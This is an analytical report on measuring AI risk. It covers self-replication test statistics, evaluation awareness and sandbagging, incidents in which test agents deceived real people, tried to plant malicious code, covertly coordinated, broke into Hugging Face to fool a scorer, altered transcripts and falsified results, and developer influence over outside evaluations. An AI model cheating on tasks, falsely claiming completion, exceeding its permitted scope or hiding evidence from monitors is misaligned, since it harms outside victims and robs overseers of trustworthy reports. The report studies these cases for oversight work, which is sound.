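A model that averages 60% across the stages of self-replication can complete the whole process much less often. Suppose its success rates at four successive stages are 90%, 90%, 40% and 20%. If the stages are independent, the model completes all four only about 6.5% of the time, compared with 13% if its rate were 60% at every stage. If the model with the uneven rates could try ten times without anyone noticing, it would have about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. An assessor therefore needs the success rate for each stage, especially the lowest, and an estimate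 of how many failures would go unnoticed.

According to AISI, a model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate itself, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them. Real services would also be harder to use than the simplified ones in the tests, and the model would have to avoid detection throughout. So the rise from 5% to 60% weakened the argument that models can't replicate themselves, but didn't prove that they can. These results are more than a year old, and they measure only capability. AISI had no evidence at the time that models would try to replicate without being told to.

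### What agents did with live internet access

In July 2026 AISI accidentally gathered evidence about propensity while comparing two simulated networks. It had seven models attack the networks in 122 runs. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet, as human attackers would have, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the runs within an hour. They found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

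In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but in several cases the outcome depended on someone's vigilance. The agents had been behaving this way since 25 July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester had also found such behaviour that month, and that some of the models' attempts on outside systems had succeeded.

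The overall rate was 8%, but it varied widely between models. Nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) had violations, compared with one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The Mythos 5 runs accounted for 17 of the actions and the Sol run for the other two. The other five models had no recorded violations in their combined 44 runs.

The true rate for Mythos 5 in this setting could be anywhere from about 10% to 36% if its runs were independent, but they probably weren't. Most of the violations came from a single agent's sustained effort, which left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some of the nine runs, the agent may therefore have picked up the idea from that earlier agent rather than arriving at it separately.

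The runs showed that an agent could deceive real people over a sustained period without anyone telling it to. They don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the models were not running in the form sold to the public and AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Errors in some task descriptions also led agents to think that no permitted solution existed. These errors don't explain all of the rule-breaking, since agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI itself had given the agents internet access, so none of them had broken out of its test environment.

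### What a clean record can prove

The five models with no violations look safe by comparison, but 44 clean runs prove very little. If each run independently goes wrong with probability p, the chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing it:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

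An evaluator who runs a model 44 times without a failure can rule out failure rates above 6.6% with 95% confidence. After 1,000 runs without a failure, that limit falls to about 0.3%, but a rate of 0.3% would still produce 3,000 failures in a million runs.

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible rate (95% confidence) | Events in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
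| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If each run lasted a day, the 30,000 or so agents that Anthropic had on its main internal platform in August would complete a million runs in about five weeks. To show that fewer than one event was likely in those five weeks, the company would need about three million test runs without an event. Tests that last for days on expensive models cannot be repeated that often.

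The true rate may be far below this limit, and the limit holds only if the test runs resemble real use. If they don't, the model could fail more than 3,000 times in a million real runs even after passing all 1,000 tests.

### Why tests may not resemble real use

One difference between tests that find high and low cheating rates is the difficulty of the tasks. According to 80,000 Hours, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task after METR made it hard enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed an impossible programming task 29% of the time. Developers report much lower cheating rates across their usual tests, which mostly contain tasks that a model can do.

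A false claim about a program is much less serious than loss of control, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose 5% of the tasks in real use are impossible, and the model makes false claims on 29% of those and on no others. A million tasks would then produce 14,500 false claims. An evaluator who used only solvable tasks would find none in 1,000 runs and put the upper limit at 3,000 per million. Adding impossible tasks would fix this error, but only if the evaluator thought to add them.

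Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to correct for. If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only about 100 of 1,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves at other times, and the ceiling on its rate of misbehaviour at those times rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises every test, the clean runs provide no information about what it does elsewhere.

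Evaluators rarely know what share of tests a model recognises. In 2025 AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did during a test). AISI reported a few cases in which models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. The true number is probably higher, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in the transcript.

A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. AISI could not establish when the agents in its July runs understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed the situation was fictional. An agent that believes its victims are imaginary may do things that it would not do to real people. If so, the 21% for Mythos 5 overstates how often it would knowingly attack strangers, though an attack would still harm a real maintainer if the agent thought he was imaginary.

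Capability tests can also mislead because a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models, including some several generations behind the best, can do this subtly when told to. It found no statement of an intention to underperform in the 2,700 transcripts. By the formula above, the rate of such statements would be below about 0.11% if the monitor catches every one, or 0.22% if it catches half. Neither figure covers a model that underperforms without writing down its intention.

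AISI's detection methods also became less accurate on harder tasks, where a hidden capability would matter most. For small models, a method that examined a model's internal activity worked well at every level of difficulty, while monitors that read only what the model wrote did worse as tasks got harder. On a larger model with a more complex task, both lost accuracy. This may be because models make more unintended mistakes on difficult tasks, which makes deliberate ones harder to detect.

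Written reasoning is the best check evaluators have on both problems, but its value depends on how far they can read and trust it. In 2025 METR used models' written reasoning to show that the models knew their cheating went against users' intentions and cheated anyway. The Frontier Risk Report found that the best models at all four companies still could not do long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them out. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Both points favour monitoring, but they describe how companies build models now. A model that could do more of its thinking without writing it down would leave less evidence, so researchers measure how hard a problem models such as OpenAI's Astra can solve without written reasoning.

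Reasoning can also be hard to follow even when it is visible. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack read fragments so terse that they often had to paraphrase them for publication, and they found these fragments difficult to interpret without a lot of context.

### What the Hugging Face attack revealed

The breakout of more than a thousand agents described in earlier sections happened at OpenAI, and its main victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation, in which METR took part. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work at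 METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires agents to use a stated flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. Between 30% and 40% of the tasks cannot be solved as instructed. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July some of them found a way to leave messages for one another. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

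Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

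The agents already had the answers, and they kept going because of a false belief about how OpenAI would mark them. Early reports said that they had been trying to steal answers. The difference matters for testing because a developer that believed those reports might only guard its answer keys better. Knowing that they were in an evaluation did not make the agents behave, and fooling the evaluator became their goal.

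A measured rate of misbehaviour can depend heavily on opportunity. About 700 agents joined the attack, which was at most 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. But of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack, more than 90% joined in, although they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. A test that kept every agent properly isolated would have detected their willingness to cheat on their own tasks, but not how readily they joined one another's projects.

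The rare-event arithmetic is also less reliable when agents influence one another. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 agents in ten batches of 100, and agents in the same batch can communicate. One agent's discovery may change how the whole batch behaves, so the evaluator has closer to ten independent observations than 1,000. Even if no trouble appears in any of the ten batches, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 26% of batches, and each troubled batch could involve dozens of agents at once.

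Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) lists what she had wrong when the investigation began, only months after she had helped to lead the Frontier Risk Report. She had expected a few separate breakouts. She had not expected agents to risk their own tasks to benefit the group, as several did by volunteering for experiments that ended their runs. She also had not seen agents make sophisticated attempts to cover up misbehaviour before. Of the agents whose transcripts the investigators had, at least 20% showed clear interest in altering those records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified results. The falsifications that the investigators found were small and obvious trials.

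METR's conclusions in May had not ruled any of this out, but they mainly concerned agents that started a deployment nobody had authorised. In July, the agents had OpenAI's permission to run on the computers assigned to them, but not to do what they did there. METR had also found agents weak at strategy and stealth. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, so tests of single agents may underestimate means as well as motive.

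The May report's more reassuring claim was that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. That claim went largely untested in July. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had called the FBI.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour first appeared in the company's research environment in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late June agents were already exchanging messages through the same internal system, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the security flaw and deleted the messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and within a day agents were communicating again.

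OpenAI had, in effect, run the test twice. The result suggests that the messages were not a fluke of one group of agents, and that removing one opportunity had not changed the tendency. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much an alignment failure as a security failure. A company that treated the June messages as evidence about its models, and not only as a software bug, would have had reason to expect the behaviour to return.

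People disagree about how much closer this brings us to serious loss of control. Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She expects agents to be capable of a hidden and lasting rogue deployment by about February 2027. One reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete a task and used communication and concealment to do it.

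The evidence on motive fits the reader's account better. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter post with the same title as the full investigation, reported that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is only partly reassuring, because a falsified record misleads whoever reads it, whatever the agent's motive, and an agent could use the same methods for a more ambitious goal. Cotra's 50% is an impression and is not based on a scale. Her forecast about rogue deployments is more useful because repeating METR's exercise could show whether it was right.

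### What the investigators could not find out

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 unredacted transcripts. They took no payment except free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so AI agents did most of the reading. Those agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts.

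GPT-5.6 Sol had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They could check its analysis with little effort by having a different developer's model analyse a sample of the same transcripts. If the two analyses differed on which agents had tried to deceive people, the investigators could read those cases themselves.

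The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Before the investigation, METR had said that outsiders should be able to examine all three. METR recommends letting them search training data for similar incidents and, in the most thorough investigations, retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

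The last omitted question matters most for predicting loss of control. To answer it, investigators would have to put the same model in similar situations with more at stake and see how far it went. But they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

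## Deciding whether developers should help design the tests

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked on the questions that their agreement with OpenAI covered. Most outside assessments of a frontier developer depend on a similar agreement, because the developer holds the data, employs the people who understand it and controls the unreleased models. An evaluator can learn little about self-improvement inside a company without its help, but a company that helps design a test may also influence the result.

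### Who designs the test and who supplies the evidence

In the simplest arrangement, the developer tests itself. For its automation index, Anthropic chose the tasks and used its own models to produce the ratings. An outsider may then review the developer's argument, as METR has done with several of Anthropic's risk reports.

Under co-design, the developer helps write the method that someone else uses to assess the developer. An outsider could instead write the method alone, with the developer only supplying access. METR's study of four companies in early 2026 was close to this, since METR chose the question and the companies provided models and private information. A government could also set the method itself or license auditors to apply one, and require developers to take part. In December 2024, no binding rule in the United States required companies to run or submit to such tests, according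 to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*.

Real assessments mix these arrangements. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR chose the questions and drew the conclusions, but two Anthropic researchers helped with the analysis, and the best-known number came from Anthropic's own version of a capabilities index. Anthropic therefore helped design part of the measurement.

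### Why evaluators need the developer's help

Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that outsiders can't easily judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside frontier developers. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he wrote that the more access reviewers have, the clearer the picture they can form. Anthropic makes the same case for its new evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), where it says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

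The November assessment supports involving developers in the design of the tests. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. An evaluator who had fixed the method in advance, using only public information, might have stopped at the first view. The scores for unreleased models, which METR could not have obtained elsewhere, also raised the estimated acceleration.

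Evaluators may need a developer's help with the method as well as access to its data. An evaluator might receive every record of merged code and still not know that the company had changed how it counted contributions that summer, which an employee could quickly point out. According to METR's account, quoted by thezvi, METR believed that the two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring AI's effect on research. It would be odd to design a measurement without asking them what could go wrong with it.

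Outsiders also have no finished method to bring. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" developers is premature, because companies don't make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to confirm or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would prefer outsiders to investigate as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about risk and looking for many kinds of evidence about them. She writes in a personal capacity, though she works at METR, which does such investigations.

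Cotra wants developers to publish much more evidence themselves, partly to help their competitors. Researchers at AI companies tell her that they read other companies' reports to learn how to train and monitor models safely, but rarely find enough practical detail in them. A shared method would also lack this detail if no developer helped to write it. For example, a rule might require every company to measure how often its monitors miss a violation, but an engineer couldn't use that rule without knowing how another company staged the violations.

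### How a developer could bend the result

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports concern among researchers and evaluators that leading developers could gain too much influence over independent reviews by restricting publication and controlling access. The critics' arguments concern definitions, evidence and training.

A company that helps to define a threshold may prefer a definition that it will not meet soon, even if it is acting in good faith. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints it is easy "to do motivated reasoning" and cut safety work a little short to stay in the race. A company can also revise a definition that it wrote itself. Anthropic promised in 2023 that before it reached its current safety level, it would specify the warning signs for the next one. It reached the current level in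 May 2025 without the detailed warning signs it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had better reasons for its later changes to the threshold for automated research, but it was again setting a threshold that it has to meet itself.

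The developer can also withhold evidence. An evaluator can request only records it knows or suspects exist, so the developer could leave out an embarrassing survey without refusing a request.

Finally, a developer that knows the test may train its models to pass it. Cotra notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations of a certain kind, and its developer trains it on the 100 situations in a published benchmark until it behaves well in all of them. The model no longer misbehaves on the benchmark, but it may still misbehave in 10% of other situations of that kind.

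Only the complaint about definitions is an argument against letting developers help design the tests. A company can withhold records from an evaluator even if it had no part in writing the method, and it can train towards any published test, whoever wrote it. A developer could also help decide what a test should measure without seeing the tasks. Excluding developers from the design would therefore remove one source of bias but leave the other two, and the designers would lose what the developers' staff know.

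These problems also matter more for some measurements than others. An evaluator who uses staffing records has to worry about missing or misleading data, but not about the model gaming the test, because a company can't train a model to change last year's headcount. Measurements of a model's behavior are vulnerable to all three problems.

### When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field was very low. Anthropic chose the method, collected the evidence and wrote the argument. METR then reviewed the report, using some non-public material, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

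Much of the problem was with a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary also counted one missing response as a negative response.

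A small sample can matter much more than a miscounted answer. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and 19 say no while one leaves the question blank. If the 19 are a random sample of a large staff, the upper 95% limit on the share of staff who think it could is 14.6%. Wrongly counting the blank as a "no" lowers that limit only to 13.9%, whereas 200 "no" answers from 200 people would lower it to 1.5%. But a reader with only the summary probably could not have found the miscount, which is a reason to let an outsider see the responses.

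METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it probably would have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. By the time of the review, METR had also run its own evaluations, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 without any reports that it had automated a key field of research. Evidence from public use exists only for released models. If the most worrying model is one that a company uses only internally, no outside users can report what it can do, and the reviewer depends much more on the developer's argument.

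METR then wrote a second version of its review, covering changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It published both versions, explained how they differed, and recommended that readers use the original, because that was its judgement of the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This was sensible, because a reviewer who suggests improvements and then approves a report that contains them is partly assessing its own work. If only the final versions were public, readers couldn't distinguish a weak argument that had needed heavy correction from one that had been sound from the start.

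The developer also decided what to leave out. Anthropic's report relied on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey, but Anthropic published none of these in full. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on specific redactions, and that METR did not review whether it was appropriate to exclude this evidence. METR did comment on redactions in its earlier review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and judged them justified on balance and accurately marked. A rule that covers only redactions would miss evidence that a company never put in its report, so nobody would have to judge whether readers should have seen it.

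The February review gives some support to each side of the debate over co-design. Anthropic's own method had weaknesses that an outsider could identify, so it is a poor arrangement for a developer to design the test alone. The faults were also fairly easy to correct once METR had seen the material, and METR recommended larger samples, more finely graded answers and different framing for future surveys. This is also co-design, but with the evaluator helping the developer to write a better test of itself.

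### What Anthropic supplied and removed in November

Anthropic gave METR much more for the November assessment. Besides the benchmark scores and staffing data already described, it provided figures on how efficiently it used its chips and data, internal surveys broken down by team, documents about research that AI had done autonomously, and forecasts of a future model's performance. It also gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny.

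METR's access to information was limited even before the redactions. METR and Anthropic had agreed in advance on a wide scope for the interviews, but it left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive even for METR. Readers can't tell how much those cases mattered, and METR may not be able to either, since it never saw the information.

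Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material, and it was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data it had seen. METR replaced that description with a summary and added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

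METR wrote that because of Anthropic's redactions, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". The redactions also limited how much more detail METR could give in its estimates of the acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's report, includes METR's admission that the report does not achieve transparency about its evidence. Cotra had called for such transparency six weeks earlier, on the standard that readers will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying but, as far as possible, shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

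The judgement mattered a great deal in this case because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Two honest teams can disagree about ambiguous evidence, and a summary gives readers only one team's interpretation. An honest summary would have given readers almost everything they needed if the evidence had been unambiguous, such as a log showing whether a model had trained its successor.

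McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He said that the details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but said the company was still assessing it. He also stressed that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions.

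The second reason is serious. If Anthropic had found a training method that doubled its efficiency, publishing the method might well speed up every competitor. But this is a much stronger reason to withhold the method than to withhold its measured effect. A competitor can learn to copy an advance from a description of it, but learns much less from being told that it accounts for a fifth of the acceleration. The argument also applies to almost any good evidence about why research has sped up, so Anthropic has most reason to remove the records that would best support METR's conclusion. Anthropic also benefits commercially from secrecy, and it decides when the danger to others justifies it.

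Neither reason explains why others shouldn't see the evidence in confidence. A second evaluator or a government agency could read the full report of about 100 pages without publishing a roadmap. The blogger thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would otherwise be no report at all. He also endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A subpoena would not depend on the company's goodwill, but a congressional committee would need technical help to judge evidence that METR's own staff found hard to interpret.

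Despite the redactions, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic about the pace the company had reported in August and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the early warning threshold. Anthropic's control over the evidence therefore did not extend to METR's conclusions. This counts against the critics' strongest claim, that a developer's help must produce a favourable verdict, but it doesn't answer the complaint that outsiders can't check the verdict.

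### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic's newest arrangement is meant to give evaluators more freedom. It uses embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and data. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools that is roughly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. It also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. McCandlish says the November assessment began well before this arrangement and is separate from it.

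In the lowest of three tiers, outsiders such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier. METR's terms have changed. Some companies once had the right to approve certain METR evaluation reports. They gave up that right for the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but could withdraw without anyone announcing it.

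| Arrangement | What the company can do | What the evaluator can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio and others in Anthropic's lowest tier | Refuse permission to publish | Only what Anthropic permits |
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Withdraw silently before approving use of its private information; redact or anonymise any of that information | That a redaction had occurred, which METR mentioned only if it seemed important enough |
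| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | That a redaction had occurred, and whether a finding depended on it |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Request redactions in a few defined categories | The nature of a redaction, and whether METR thinks it justified |

The right to withdraw silently can mislead readers even if no company uses it to hide anything. If five companies joined a study and the one with the worst results left before publication, readers would see four fairly reassuring cases and have no reason to suspect a fifth. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

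The embedded terms would be a large improvement, but how much they change depends on which categories of information Anthropic can remove. CNA and UA.News mention customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Neither mentions training methods or computing power, which were central to the November assessment. But when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it gave "compute or training information" as examples of material too commercially sensitive to share publicly. If the categories are as narrow as the two outlets suggest, Anthropic would have to leave in much of what it removed in November. If they also cover any information about training, the main change is that METR can say it disagrees. The embedded team's first substantial report should show how broad the categories are.

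### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which developers don't pay, meets the equity and financial conditions more easily than the operational one. It uses access and tokens that developers provide, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and it can't study an AI company from the inside if the company stops letting it in. It may therefore hesitate to publish something that would lose it access, even if its contract allows publication. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that this has not silenced it, though outsiders would not know about criticism it chose not to make.

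METR saw the weakness of informal access early. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had piloted informal tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and calls for formal arrangements and access commitments. The embedded arrangement is more formal, but Anthropic still chose the evaluator, assigned it to a tier and set the terms. Besides METR and SecureBio, Anthropic is working with the consulting firm Accenture and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Having more evaluators would make Anthropic less dependent on METR's judgement, but would also give it more choice over whom to invite back.

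OpenAI has said that it will introduce embedded evaluators too, according to UA.News. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By Anthropic's description, the signatories pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". An auditor checks a company against a standard, while an evaluator such as METR may be trying to find out what the standard should be. A company could therefore claim to have kept the pledge by hiring an auditor to confirm that it followed its own policy, without anyone measuring how fast its research was accelerating. The accord is also voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

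Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom banking regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is apt in one way, since a permanent inspector can see how a bank makes decisions, not only the accounts it prepares for a visit. But bank inspectors work for a regulator, which can order a bank to change what it does. METR's staff can publish their findings and try to persuade Anthropic, which can end the arrangement.

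Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes a more practical objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says that large banks have teams of resident examiners who follow a process developed over decades, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and says the real test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, or about 880 for each METR evaluator, not counting the 30,000 agents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is more enthusiastic. He calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for and hopes it becomes standard.

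Krell is probably right that six people can't examine everything, and that would be a decisive objection if their job were to certify the whole company as safe. It matters less if they choose a few important questions and examine those properly, as METR did in November with about two and a half full-time staff. The choice of questions is then very important, and the six should make it themselves. METR took a step toward this in October, when it published a list of questions about AI's acceleration of research that it thinks the public needs answered. Readers can compare this list with what a developer allows METR to investigate.

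A government could give evaluators the legal right of access they lack, but it would need to know what to require. Cotra's objection to auditing also applies here. Without a settled method, a licensed auditor would have to adopt one, and the most complete might well be those that developers had written for themselves. Cotra thinks managing the risk of losing control of AI will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the whole industry and internationally. She wants scientists outside the companies to help set these standards, because those scientists would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than the companies' employees from faster AI development.

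### Keeping help with the method separate from control of the result

The evaluator should make the final decision on definitions. Developers could comment on a draft method, and the evaluator could publish their comments with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. If Anthropic argued that steady progress should not count as acceleration, readers would know that the argument came from Anthropic and could judge it with that in mind. The evaluator should also choose its main analysis before it sees the results. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so an evaluator who chose afterwards could have reported either almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling from the same data.

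For tests of behaviour, the developer can help describe the kinds of situation that matter, while the evaluator writes the tasks and keeps some of them secret. In the earlier example, a model trained on 100 known situations misbehaved in none of them but in 10% of others. Testing it on 29 new situations would give the evaluator a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once (1 − 0.9^29), if the situations are independent. But the developer's computers receive each task when the model attempts it, so the evaluator would need new tasks the next time or a way to confirm that the developer had not trained on the old ones.

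The evaluator could make withheld evidence easier to notice by publishing how many items it asked for, how many the company refused and which finding each refusal affected. It could also state whether redacted evidence raised or lowered its estimate. A sentence such as "the redacted evidence made us more confident that the pace had doubled" would show readers which way the evidence pointed while revealing almost nothing about training methods to competitors. Cotra adds that when evaluators explain their evidence and methods, outsiders can assess the evaluators too, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

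An agreement could also protect an evaluator who reaches an unwelcome conclusion. It could guarantee access for a fixed term and let the company end it early only if it published the reason, which would make it harder to remove METR after a critical report. The agreement could also require the company to announce its withdrawal from any joint study.

None of these measures lets outsiders interpret ambiguous evidence that they can't see. For that, a second team would have to work from the same records without knowing the first team's answer. The second team could accept the same secrecy terms, so Anthropic's worry about a roadmap would not rule this out. The November assessment took METR about 27 person-weeks of work by a small team. Repeating it would take about as much work again, plus time from Anthropic's staff, and would show how much the answer depended on who had read the evidence.

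## Turning separate measurements into an agreed method

Anthropic publishes the share of its research that AI leads, and OpenAI publishes the share of its researchers' tasks that agents complete on their own. Nobody can convert one figure into the other, so readers can't tell which company has automated more of its research. Under an agreed method, both companies would record the same things in the same way, and another team could check the results.

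### What a developer could record

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Several of them address whether people still supervise the research, which counting code does not show. The paper defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation may widen this gap, because agents produce more work for people to check, or narrow it, because agents leave full logs and can help with the checking.

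One of the simplest metrics is capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes on compute:

capital share = compute costs for research / total research spending × 100

Capital share should rise as AI takes over work from staff. Companies already track research spending for tax purposes, so they could calculate it cheaply. But capital share also rises when chips become more expensive or a company pays for a larger training run. A developer that spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75%. If chip prices rise by half, the share rises to 82% even though the company hasn't automated any work.

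Chan and colleagues suggest combining capital share with a breakdown of how the company uses its compute. This would also help show whether an acceleration could sustain itself. Suppose two developers both have a capital share of 80%, but one spends 10% of its research budget on running AI researchers and the other spends 40%. If one more point on the capabilities index adds 25% more AI labour, it raises research effort by 2.5% at the first company and 10% at the second. To sustain the loop, each point must raise research effort by about 15% or 7%, depending on which of the two earlier estimates of algorithmic progress is right. The first company is well short of both figures and the second has passed the lower one, a difference that doesn't appear in their capital shares.

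Software could also log how researchers spend their time, using AI to classify what is on their screens. A shift from writing code to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation. The log would also narrow the estimate of staff uplift based on code volume. However, it would miss any thinking that people do away from their desks, and staff may object to the surveillance. The time recorded for reviewing could also give a false impression of oversight. If reviewing rises from 10% to 15% of staff time while agents triple their output, people spend half as long checking each piece of work.

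A company could track loss of control by counting subversion incidents, in which an AI system tries to sabotage an experiment, plant a backdoor in code or manipulate an evaluation. For each one, staff would record what the system tried to do, how they found out, how much damage it could have caused and whether it seemed to be pursuing a goal or to have misunderstood its instructions. A rising count may only mean that the monitors have improved, so the company could also stage attempts in a controlled copy of its systems and measure the share that the monitors catch.

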